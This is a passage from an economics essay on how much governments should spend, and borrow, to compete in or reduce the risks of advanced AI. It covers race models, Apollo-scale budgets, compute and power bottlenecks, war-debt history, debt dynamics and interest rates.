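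Trust and the ability to see a rival stop are central to two other models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop permanently. The race ends before the danger becomes too great if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but both may continue until disaster if they find out slowly. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire at first, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. Firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and either can happen at levels in between. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while secret AI models make it harder.

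The authors think both models may also apply to the United States and China. If so, spending on safety research, or on ways to verify what a rival is doing, could make it sensible for both countries to slow down, as well as protecting one country's own AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a verified pause between countries can last only a limited time, and that cheaper monitoring and faster responses to cheating would extend it.

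There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result gives states a reason to doubt that a rival will give up once it falls behind.

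### What reducing the risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones asked how much a country should spend to make AI less dangerous, rather than to get it first. His 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10m that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, or $1.6tn for the United States today.

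Jones compares this with the COVID pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced activity to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even if the lives of future generations are given no value. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $320bn a year.

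The best budget depends heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's summary of the research by klementoninvesting, gives a best budget of 5.9% of GDP if spending that much would reduce the risk by a fifth. Giving weight to future generations raises this to 29.5% in one case. Nobody has good evidence about how much a given amount of safety spending would reduce the risk, so these figures are a better argument for finding out than for spending the money.

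Spending on safety has a great advantage over spending on a race, because a rival has no reason to cancel its effect. If American researchers found and published a reliable way to control advanced AI, both China and the United States would be safer. In Tullock's raffle, by contrast, each side's spending reduces the other's chance of winning. But the same marginal rule applies to both kinds of spending. At $10m a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400tn, so another $1bn for safety would be justified if it reduced the chance of losing them all by about one in 3.4 million. The spending would easily meet that test, but only if the research works.

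### Testing a proposed budget

Officials who ask for another billion should be able to say what it would change, such as securing chips that would otherwise go to a rival or fixing a security weakness that would otherwise remain open. They should then estimate how much this would raise the chance of a good outcome, and explain why private investors would not have paid for it anyway. The value of winning is not enough to set the budget, because it doesn't show how much difference the extra money would make.

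The estimate must also account for the rival's response. Suppose two equal states are competing for the $20tn prize and spending $1tn each. If one doubles its budget, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%, and it gains $3.3tn on average at a cost of $1.3tn. If the rival also doubles its budget, the odds return to 50% and each side has wasted its extra trillion. In Tullock's model, the rival does best by going further and raising its budget to about $3.5tn, which would cut the first state's chance to 36%. An adviser should therefore ask to see the odds with no response, a matching response and a larger one.

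Governments should decide what would make them stop before they start spending, because someone in a programme that employs thousands of people will always argue for one more year. They can release the money in stages and set conditions for each. Spending on speed might end if the last stage produced too little progress to meet the marginal rule, if the project failed a safety test, or if the rival accepted a limit that inspectors could check. Money already spent should not affect that decision, because stopping will not recover it.

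## Checking what public money can buy

To work out what another billion dollars should achieve, officials need to know what is for sale. If a government wants more power stations, experienced researchers or advanced chips than the world can supply in a given year, it will mostly pay more for the ones that already exist.

### Comparing AI spending with Apollo

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. At today's GDP, that share would be about $128bn a year.

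Private companies already spend several times as much. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $640bn that year on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. The planned total rose to about $725bn after their first-quarter results. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put it at $745bn in July, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put it at $720–740bn by late October. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5bn because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity.

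| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720–740bn | 2.3% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to today's GDP | $128bn a year | 0.4% |
| Pentagon's request for government-owned AI infrastructure, 2027 | $46bn | 0.14% |
| Department of Energy's AI request, 2027 | $1.2bn | Under 0.01% |

An Apollo-sized programme would add

$128bn ÷ $730bn ≈ 0.18, or 18%,

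to what the four companies are spending this year. They spent more than $210bn in the third quarter alone, so they get through an Apollo budget about every eight weeks.

The 18% is only a rough guide. The companies' totals include data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses, and much of their computing power serves customers, whereas a state could use all of its share to train models. If the companies devoted a tenth (an invented figure) of their $730bn to training, an extra $128bn would nearly triple spending on training.

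However, the same public budget will add proportionally less next year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1tn in 2027. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Bank of America estimates $1.16tn for the largest cloud companies. An Apollo-sized programme would add only 11–13% to these sums.

### What Washington spends on AI

No single budget line covers federal spending on AI. For the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked for $1.2bn for AI at the Department of Energy, partly to support seven supercomputers, according to GovExec (2026). The Pentagon asked for much more. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports a request for $46bn of government-owned AI infrastructure. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* describes a $29.5bn plan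 for secure data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a smaller line that received no money in the previous two years. These requests may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

By mid-October Congress had not approved the $46bn. It was part of a $350bn defence package that the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House had allowed only $60bn for defence, mainly for munitions and current conflicts, and that the Senate had stalled. Even the full $46bn would equal less than three weeks of the four companies' spending.

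Governments can announce money for AI without increasing total public spending. The White House pledged $5bn for AI in science, but Scientific American (2026) reports that the money will come from agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation while overall federal research funding falls.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a model the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it tried as hard as it had on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They assumed that the government would merge the companies' computing power into one project and spend up to $244bn a year in total, or 0.8% of GDP at the time. That share is double the usual figure for Apollo because they counted all of NASA's spending, including its other programmes.

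They then calculated how much computing three years of that spending would buy. They assumed that hardware would take 80% of the money and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing every year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they could do 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave them the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a chip Nvidia launched in 2022) and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

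Their overall answer was 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and 500 times the largest training run known at the time. They thought a national project could reach this scale about two years early.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought power would not hold the project back, because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Building 7.4 GW would cost about $8bn, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

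Berg and Ho meant the $244bn as the total for a project that had absorbed the companies' computing power, so adding it to the companies' own budgets would count many of the same chips twice. They left out the effect of such large orders on chip prices, and warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off supplies. Engineers would also need time for smaller test runs, however many chips they had.

Private spending has since grown greatly. Berg and Ho expected American AI hardware to cost about $230bn a year on average. According to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales reached $107.6bn in a single quarter of 2026, including $60.1bn from the largest cloud companies. United Daily News reports that Oracle alone plans to add 7 GW of data centres over the next few years. That is nearly as much power as the whole national project would have needed.

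Public money would therefore make less difference than seemed likely in 2025, and putting the computers in one place would probably matter more. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring its progress forward by about a year. But a project that began in January 2027 would have one year to meet their deadline instead of three, and would have to rely largely on machines that companies had already bought.

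### What takes years to build

| What the project needs | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| A large cluster of chips | 16 months is usually very fast, though xAI built one in just over four |
| A new data-centre site | Two to three more years for two that Meta will lease in Texas and Louisiana |
| A power plant above 3 GW | About five years, based on past projects |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | About five years from application to operation for plants finished in 2023 |
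| A factory for advanced chips | More than three years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona |
| A new AI researcher | About five years for a doctorate, and longer to learn to run a frontier project |

The times for clusters and power plants come from Berg and Ho, and Meta's dates come from Fitzgerald. Some of this work can be done at the same time, but a site can't open until the slowest part is finished. A government could order chips and a building together and still wait years for the electricity.

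Existing chip factories can increase output sooner than new ones can open, but AI chips also need fast memory, and a shortage of either chips or memory will delay servers. Earlier in 2026, Meta raised its spending forecast partly because it expected "higher component pricing" as chips and memory became more expensive, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), so part of the increase bought no extra computing power.

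Large companies have already reserved future supplies. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* counts about $3.2tn of future lease and purchase commitments by Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. A state spending the same share of today's GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak would take 25 years to spend that much. Some of the commitments run for decades and some have nothing to do with AI, but a state that starts buying late will often have to buy out another customer or order a supplier to serve it first.

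A state AI project would run short of researchers before it ran short of money. A higher salary can draw an experienced engineer from Anthropic to the project, but it doesn't increase the number of experienced engineers in the country. Security checks further reduce the number of people the project can hire, and the people best able to train newcomers are the ones it most needs for its own work.

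### What a state can add

The government's most useful contributions may cost comparatively little. It can offer its own land and speed up permits, which saves time that a company could not buy. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

The government can also give an AI project priority for electricity and equipment. Berg and Ho suggest using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders for power equipment first, or to take electricity from nearby plants. They calculate that expanding two planned sites to 7.4 GW each would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's. They think local people would barely notice, because plants elsewhere could make up the loss. That may not be true on a very hot day, when the whole region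 needs its spare capacity.

Companies cannot buy classified data. Records of nuclear tests or foreign military communications could make a model much better at defence work, though they would probably do little for its general ability. The government can also warn developers about spies and help vet their staff, and a bigger private security budget cannot fully replace this help.

Pooling existing computers is the state's most powerful tool, but also its most disruptive, because people already use them. A project that took over most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's capacity would leave their customers with slower services or none. The companies would also lose sales that help pay for new data centres, so the government might have to replace that money the following year.

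### Separating new capacity from captured capacity

A government programme can buy chips without increasing the country's total supply. Suppose it buys a million chips at $40,000 each. Manufacturers make 200,000 more than they otherwise would have, and the other 800,000 would have gone to other customers. If 500,000 of those would have gone to American AI developers, the country gains only 500,000 chips for AI from the purchase. The purchase costs $40bn, so each additional chip costs $80,000.

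Of those 500,000 chips, 300,000 would have gone to foreign customers or American firms in other industries. Depriving a rival of chips could help the government, but the project's accounts don't include the harm of taking them from an ally's hospitals.

The same check applies to electricity. When Berg and Ho wrote, energy companies already intended much of the 8.8 GW of new gas capacity for data centres. Redirecting that capacity to a state project would change who trained the largest model without increasing the electricity supply.

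Capacity taken from other users can still be worth paying for. One developer with all the chips could train a model that none of ten developers could train with a tenth of the chips each. But officials should then defend the purchase as a way to concentrate computing power, and count what the other users lose.

### How a crash programme goes wrong

If factories cannot make more, extra money mainly raises prices. Suppose American buyers were spending $730bn on a fixed supply of AI equipment, and the government added $128bn while everyone else kept to their budgets. Prices would rise by 18%. The government would get 15% of the equipment, and companies would get 15% less than before. If factories could raise output by 10%, prices would still rise by about 7%.

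Public money can also replace private money. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle cut their share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026 as their capital spending overtook the cash from their operations, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). If the government paid for data centres these companies were going to build anyway, the companies could spend the savings on share buybacks again. Suppose a company received $20bn and cut its own data-centre budget by $15bn. Total investment would rise by only $5bn, so each extra dollar of investment would cost taxpayers four dollars.

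Public money would buy more if private spending fell, because suppliers might then have spare capacity and offer lower prices. In November, 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). A government could prepare sites and contracts now and order most of the chips only if prices fell.

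Chips bought too early go out of date in storage. With computing per dollar improving by 30% a year, $50bn of chips that wait two years for electricity can do only as much as about $30bn of new ones. Google expects its servers to last around six years, so a two-year wait also uses up about a third of the chips' normal life if they age as fast in storage as in use.

Even a successful programme can cost far more than first estimated. Officials first expected the Manhattan Project to cost $148m up to 1944, but it had cost $2.2bn by the end of 1946. The project followed two routes to the bomb's fuel because nobody knew which would work. Congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a "blank check" in 1944. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had a clear goal and a government customer, but the Synthetic Fuels Corporation depended on selling fuel in the market. It backed large energy plants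 that industry considered too risky, and it closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. A public data centre meant to cover its costs by renting out computers could fail in the same way if private computing became cheaper.

### Signs an auditor can look for

An auditor should compare the programme with what companies would probably have built without it, using forecasts and contracts from before the government announced it. Comparing the first year with the last would give the programme credit for private growth that was already under way. Several findings should worry the auditor:

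- Spending has risen much faster than the amount of working computing power.
- Chips are sitting in warehouses, or in finished buildings without electricity.
- Suppliers have signed large new contracts but have not ordered machinery, hired workers or started new factories.
- Companies have delayed or cancelled their own projects soon after receiving public money.
- The project counts researchers it hired from other American developers as additions to national capacity.
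- Managers report dollars committed or gigawatts announced, but cannot say how many chips ran last month or what they trained.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A warehouse may hold chips for a few weeks while engineers test the cooling, and a supplier may need several months to plan a factory. If the same chips are still there a year later, officials should stop buying more and spend the money on fixing whatever is keeping the chips from being used.

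## Borrowing the money and carrying the debt

The largest AI programmes a government might consider would cost far more than one year's budget could cover. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic could take up to 14% of US GDP, and matching an equal rival in Tullock's raffle could take about 12%. The US government collects about 17% of GDP a year and already spends more than that. It would have to borrow, so it needs to know what interest lenders would charge and who would carry the debt if the AI fell short of expectations.

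### Why governments borrow in emergencies

The economist Robert Barro gave the standard argument in *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (1979). Doubling a tax rate more than doubles the harm the tax does. A government should therefore keep its tax rates fairly steady, borrow when its spending is unusually high, and repay when spending returns to normal. Economists call this tax smoothing.

Suppose the harm from a tax rises with the square of its rate, and a government that normally takes 20% of GDP in tax needs another 20% for a single year. If it doubles the tax rate, the harm that year goes from 400 units (20²) to 1,600, an increase of 1,200. If it borrows instead and sets the rate at 21% for the next twenty years, the harm rises by 41 units a year (21² − 20²), or 820 in all. Borrowing does about a third less harm, provided the economy grows as fast as interest builds up.

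Barro's tax-smoothing argument for borrowing applies only to temporary spending. A government that expects the AI race to end in three years has a good reason to borrow for it, but one that expects the race to last decades should raise taxes from the start. Jamie McGeever, a Reuters columnist, expects governments to ignore calls to cut their debts while they compete over technology, weapons and energy. If he is right, this spending is permanent, and tax smoothing does not justify borrowing for it.

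### How Britain and the United States carried their war debts

Both countries borrowed heavily in the world wars. Estimates differ a little, but the ratios of public debt to GDP were roughly these:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Under 30% | 3% |
| 1919 | 140% | 33% |
| On entering the Second World War | 150% | 42% |
| 1946 | 250% | 106% |
| 1974 | 50% | 23% |

Britain won the First World War and then struggled with its war debt for a generation. Through the 1920s it ran a very large primary surplus (revenue minus non-interest spending) of nearly 7% of GDP. But the government was also pushing prices down to restore the pound's pre-war value in gold. The debt stayed fixed in pounds while incomes in pounds shrank, and by 1930 debt had risen to about 170% of GDP. In 1932 the government persuaded holders of its largest war loan to accept 3.5% interest instead of 5%. It finished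 repaying that loan in 2015.

The debts of the Second World War shrank much faster. The economists Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball found that growth explains only part of the fall in the United States, although people often say that both countries grew out of their debts. The US government also ran primary surpluses, the Federal Reserve held interest rates on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5% until 1951, and inflation was higher than lenders expected. Prices rose by about 14% in 1947, so anyone holding a 2.5% bond lost more than a tenth of its purchasing power that year. Acalin and Ball calculate that without the surpluses, the capped rates and the unexpected inflation, the ratio of debt to GDP would have fallen only to 74% by 1974, instead of 23%.

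Britain also kept interest rates low, and it restricted how much money savers could take abroad. Savers in both countries thus paid off part of the war debt without voting for a tax. A government would find that harder today, because investors can move their money within seconds and would sell their bonds if they expected a cap.

### Wartime borrowing as a precedent for AI

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner lists wartime borrowing among the precedents for huge investment in AI. By his figures, Britain, France and Germany each borrowed more than 100% of GDP in the First World War, and the United States more than 20%. In the Second World War, Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100%, and the United States more than 60%. The British and American figures fit the rise in those countries' debt-to-GDP ratios.

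He used them to argue that investment of about $1tn a year was possible, much of it private. The comparison is fair at that scale, roughly 3% of GDP, but it is a much weaker argument for borrowing without limit, because most of the countries on his list fared badly afterwards. Hyperinflation wiped out Germany's war bonds in 1923, and inflation did the same to Japan's after 1945. France repaid its lenders in francs that had lost most of their value. Britain won again in 1945, but had to borrow $3.75bn from the United States the next year and made the last payment in 2006.

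Only the United States came through both world wars with a debt it could carry comfortably, and it entered the second owing 42% of GDP. If it borrowed another 60% of GDP today, its debt would reach 160% of GDP, far above the 1946 peak. Wartime governments also rationed goods and controlled prices, so families could do little with their wages except buy bonds. In an AI race, people would still be free to spend their money or invest it in AI companies.

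### What the United States already owes

The federal deficit was $1.99tn in the financial year that ended in September, according to The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026). WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that the Treasury puts this at 6.2% of GDP. Net interest was a record $1.05tn, more than half of the deficit. The rest, about 2.9% of GDP, is the primary deficit, so the government would be adding to its debt even if it paid no interest.

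Total federal debt is above $40tn, including what the government owes to its own pension and other funds. Without that part, the debt held by the public is about 100% of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office projected in February, in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), that this debt would reach 120% of GDP in 2036, when interest would cost $2.1tn a year.

The forecast assumed that the ten-year Treasury bond would pay 4.1% on average in 2026. On 3 December it was paying 5.06% (More, 2026, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that if rates stay about a percentage point above the forecast, interest could cost $2.8tn a year, or 5.9% of GDP, within about a decade (Collection Industry News, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). About a third of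 the publicly held debt, more than $10tn, falls due within twelve months. Each extra percentage point of interest on that third costs $100bn a year.

The International Monetary Fund, which also counts the debts of state and local governments, put American debt at 123.9% of GDP for 2025 (IMF 2026). Its April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* projects debt of 142% of GDP for the United States and 127% for China by 2031, so both of the main rivals would start a spending race already in debt.

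The same report warned that the United States has issued so many Treasury bonds that it is losing an old advantage. Investors have long accepted lower interest on Treasuries than on other safe investments because they could sell them at any moment and were sure of repayment. According to Fortune (2026), this advantage has reversed by one measure, with Treasuries recently paying more interest than comparable bonds of other rich countries, after allowing for the cost of exchanging currencies. Large cloud companies are also selling record amounts of debt to pay for AI, so a government that borrowed to help its AI companies would compete with them for the same lenders.

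New borrowing also makes the old debt dearer. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, estimates that each percentage point on the debt ratio adds 0.015 points to long-term interest rates, according to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*. With debt at 100% of GDP, the increase eventually applies to a hundred times the amount that caused it, as the government replaces its old bonds. A new bond that pays 5% therefore costs the government

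5% + 100 × 0.015% = 6.5%.

For the $3.8tn budget in Tullock's raffle, the yearly bill would be about $250bn, not the $190bn that a 5% rate suggests.

### The rule for the debt ratio

A simple rule shows how the debt ratio changes from one year to the next:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) − primary balance.

Here *r* is the average interest rate on the debt and *g* is the growth rate of nominal GDP, which includes inflation. The primary balance is a share of GDP and is negative when there is a deficit. If *g* is higher than *r*, GDP grows faster than interest adds to the debt, so the ratio falls even if the primary balance is zero. If *r* is higher, the government needs a primary surplus to keep the ratio from rising.

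Suppose a crash programme has pushed the debt to 150% of GDP. If AI then makes the economy grow by 20% a year, while interest is 12% and the primary budget balances, the ratio falls to

150% × (1.12/1.20)¹⁰ ≈ 75%,

which is half, in ten years. If growth is an ordinary 4% and interest 4.5%, holding the ratio at 150% takes a primary surplus of 0.7% of GDP every year. With interest at 6%, it takes 2.9%.

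The rule also helps to judge Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that real growth of 3% a year, meaning growth after inflation, would let the US outgrow its debt. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*, find that 3% would roughly hold the debt ratio steady, but note that the US has grown that fast in only five years since 2000. UA.News reports higher estimates of the growth needed, with 3.5–4% from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, and 5–6% from Swagel, who assumes interest rates of 4–5%.

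Much of this disagreement is probably about interest. With debt at 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.9% and interest at 4–5%, the rule requires nominal growth of 7–8%, the same figure Swagel gives. The government currently pays only about 3.5% on average, because it issued many of its bonds when rates were lower, and inflation has raised nominal growth to about 6%. The debt ratio is therefore rising by less than a point a year. The problem gets worse as the older bonds fall due and the government replaces them at higher rates.

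AI could raise economic growth, but few economists expect as large an increase as some technologists do. In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Platypus Economics), Justin Wolfers writes that economists who are enthusiastic about AI talk of growth rising from 2% to 3%, while some technologists expect 10% a year or far more. He accepts that the technologists could be right. A finance ministry should at least know whether its borrowing plans depend on their forecast.

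### If the country wins, loses or does neither

The case for unlimited spending assumes that the debt would be trivial if the country won and wouldn't matter if it lost. Elon Musk made a version of the first claim in 2025, when he said that AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the American debt crisis (reported in Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*).

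He could be right if growth is fast enough, but the debt would take a while to become trivial. In the example with 20% growth, the economy grows sixfold over the decade, and the government still owes 75% of GDP at the end. If lenders also demanded 20% interest, the ratio of debt to GDP would not fall.

Musk also expects prices to fall as AI makes goods plentiful, which would hurt a government with old debts, as it hurt Britain in the 1920s. If output grew by 10% a year while prices fell by 8%, nominal GDP would grow by only 1.2%. A debt of 100% of GDP at 5% interest would then reach 120% of GDP in five years, even if the government balanced its budget before interest payments. If interest rates dropped to zero, as Musk thinks they would, the government could borrow cheaply, but it would still owe the old rate on bonds it had already sold.

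Debt also still matters to some people after a defeat. The German families who lost their savings in 1923 had lent them to their own government. In a modern state, pension funds and banks hold a large share of the bonds, so a default would ruin many of the people the programme was supposed to protect. Supporters of unlimited spending can rightly say that in the most extreme defeats, a country under a hostile superintelligence would have worse problems than debt. After a milder defeat, though, the country would still have a government, pensioners and creditors.

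The most serious gap in the argument is the case where AI matters a great deal but nobody wins decisively. Several countries have it, growth improves somewhat, and the debt remains. To hold its debt at 150% of GDP with growth at 4% and interest at 4.5%, the United States would have to turn a primary deficit of 2.9% of GDP into a surplus of 0.7%. That would take tax rises or spending cuts worth about $1.2tn a year at today's prices, or about $1.9tn if interest were 6%. The US defence budget is about $0.9tn.

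Even someone who accepts both halves of the claim should count the debt in this third case. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody wins decisively, and that a dollar of debt costs $1.30, including the harm from taxes, in that case and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is then

0.6 × $1.30 = $0.78.

With a $20tn prize, $1bn of spending would have to raise the chance of winning by at least 0.0039 percentage points, instead of the 0.0065 required when the debt always matters. The claim therefore justifies a large discount of 40% on borrowed money, but it doesn't justify spending on a programme that achieves nothing.

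### What lenders charge in advance

Lenders who fear a defeat will charge for it in advance. If they would accept 5% on a safe bond and see a 2% chance each year of losing everything, they need a rate *i* that satisfies

0.98 × (1 + *i*) = 1.05,

or about 7.1%. At a 5% yearly chance of total loss they need 10.5%. With debt at 150% of GDP and growth at 4%, a rate of 7.1% requires a primary surplus of about 4.5% of GDP. The country starts paying for its possible defeat years before it happens, and it pays whether or not the defeat ever comes.

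Interest rates may rise even if lenders trust the government completely. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish explain why in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People save mainly to have more money later. They have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich anyway, and none if they expect it to kill them. Either way they lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

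In the usual formula, the interest rate after inflation is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of catastrophe, and the growth of their consumption multiplied by how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If impatience is 1% and the multiplier is one, then growth of 2% with no danger gives a rate of 3%. The rate rises to 11% if everyone expects growth of 10%, or to 8% if growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe. Chow and colleagues also compared growth forecasts with the interest on inflation-protected bonds, and found that rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

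The timing is bad for a government in a race, because interest rates rise when investors become convinced that advanced AI is coming, while growth rises only when it arrives. If the interest rate *r* went to 8% while the growth rate *g* stayed at 4% for five years, a debt of 150% of GDP would grow to about 181% before the boom began, assuming the government had to refinance all of it at the new rate.

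A treasury that expected such a boom would sell thirty-year bonds now, while investors still doubted it. According to Collection Industry News, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is instead selling more short-term debt and retiring long-term bonds. That would make sense if rates were about to fall, as Musk predicts, but it exposes the government to the rise in rates that Chow and colleagues describe. The IMF criticised this practice in April.

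The past year's high yields may have more ordinary causes than investors starting to believe in transformative AI. Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026) mentions inflation after the war with Iran, the federal deficit and the large volume of bonds issued by AI companies, among other causes. The economist Robin Brooks blames the deficit. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he argues that if AI had been pushing up long-term rates, they should have come down when AI shares fell sharply during a week in early November. The ten-year yield did ease, but the rate that markets expect on a ten-year bond bought ten years from now did not, as Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt* explains.

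This is decent evidence against AI as the main cause, though one week of data isn't enough to be sure. Investors were worried about permits and rules for data centres, and they could expect these to hurt AI shares next year without changing their view of growth in the 2040s.

Promising growth can itself be expensive. In *Trump now plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt* (Pringle, 2026), a Wharton economist warned that a government has a credibility problem if it tells lenders it will grow out of its debt and they see no improvement a year later.

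### Whether the growth would reach the treasury

Faster growth reduces the debt only if the government can tax it. The most useful estimate for the United States is from *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a Brookings Institution working paper that models a once-in-a-generation increase in productivity. If the increase behaved like earlier booms, it would cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to about 2%.

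They then added five effects that an AI boom might have:

- People live longer, so the government pays more in pensions and health care.
- Displaced workers claim more income support.
- Income moves from wages to profits, on which tax rates are lower.
- Interest rates rise.
- An AI arms race increases defence spending.

Together these effects could cancel more than half of the gain. CBO expects a deficit of 6.7% of GDP in 2036, and the boom alone would cut that by about five percentage points. If the effects cancelled more than half of that cut, the deficit would still be above 4% of GDP. A government that borrows to win an arms race would also cause one of the five effects itself.

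Other estimates vary widely. Bove (2026) reports a Penn Wharton model estimate that AI could reduce deficits by $400bn by 2035. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner calculates that faster productivity growth would instead raise the deficit, to 7.9% of GDP rather than 7.2%, because health care and interest would both cost more. This estimate is the most pessimistic, and it depends heavily on health prices rising as the rest of the economy becomes more productive, so it would be weaker if AI made medicine cheaper.

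The tax base may matter more than the growth rate. By CBO's figures for 2026, wages are 42% of GDP and payroll taxes raise 5.7% of GDP, or about 14 cents per dollar of wages. Domestic corporate profits are 11.1% of GDP and the corporate tax raises 1.3%, or about 12 cents per dollar of profit. Workers also pay income tax on nearly all their wages, while shareholders pay it only on dividends and on gains from shares they sell, usually at lower rates. When a company replaces an employee with software and keeps the saving as profit, tax revenue will usually fall.

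Yale's Budget Lab estimates that rapid AI growth could bring in about half as much extra revenue by 2030 if more income goes to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*. Bove reports that Moody's, a firm that rates the safety of government bonds, thinks lost taxes on labour could equal or exceed all the other tax revenue governments gain from AI, and that the costs will come before the gains.

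US corporate tax receipts have not yet risen with the AI boom. They fell by about $70bn in the 2026 financial year, to $381bn, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026* (2026). The main reason seems to be the tax cuts Congress passed in 2025. Third Way, a think tank, adds that companies can deduct the cost of AI investment from their taxable income, so a building boom may lower receipts for a while even if it pays off later.

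In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that if AI can eventually do almost all paid work, governments would first rely more on taxing what people buy, since taxes on wages would no longer raise much. Later, AI systems might produce most of the output and also use much of it, for example to build more data centres. A tax on human consumption would miss that part of the economy, so governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the rate to harvesting a forest, where taking too much now leaves less to grow.

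So the country that wins the race also needs a law that taxes the gains. Passing it beforehand would be wise, because the owners of superintelligence might be much harder to tax once they had it. It would also help reassure lenders, who could see where their repayment would come from.

### Guarantees and the OpenAI dispute

A government can support AI without borrowing at first, by promising to repay a company's loans if the company cannot. Lenders then charge the company little more than they charge the government. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, borrowed at 9.75% in April, according to The Next Web's *The US government and the AI industry are both betting on debt*. A full guarantee might bring such a rate down to around 5%, saving nearly $10bn a year on $200bn of loans. Taxpayers would take on the risk of default, and would get nothing in return unless the government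 charged a fee.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". After an outcry she wrote that she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one of the leading American developers failed, others would take its place.

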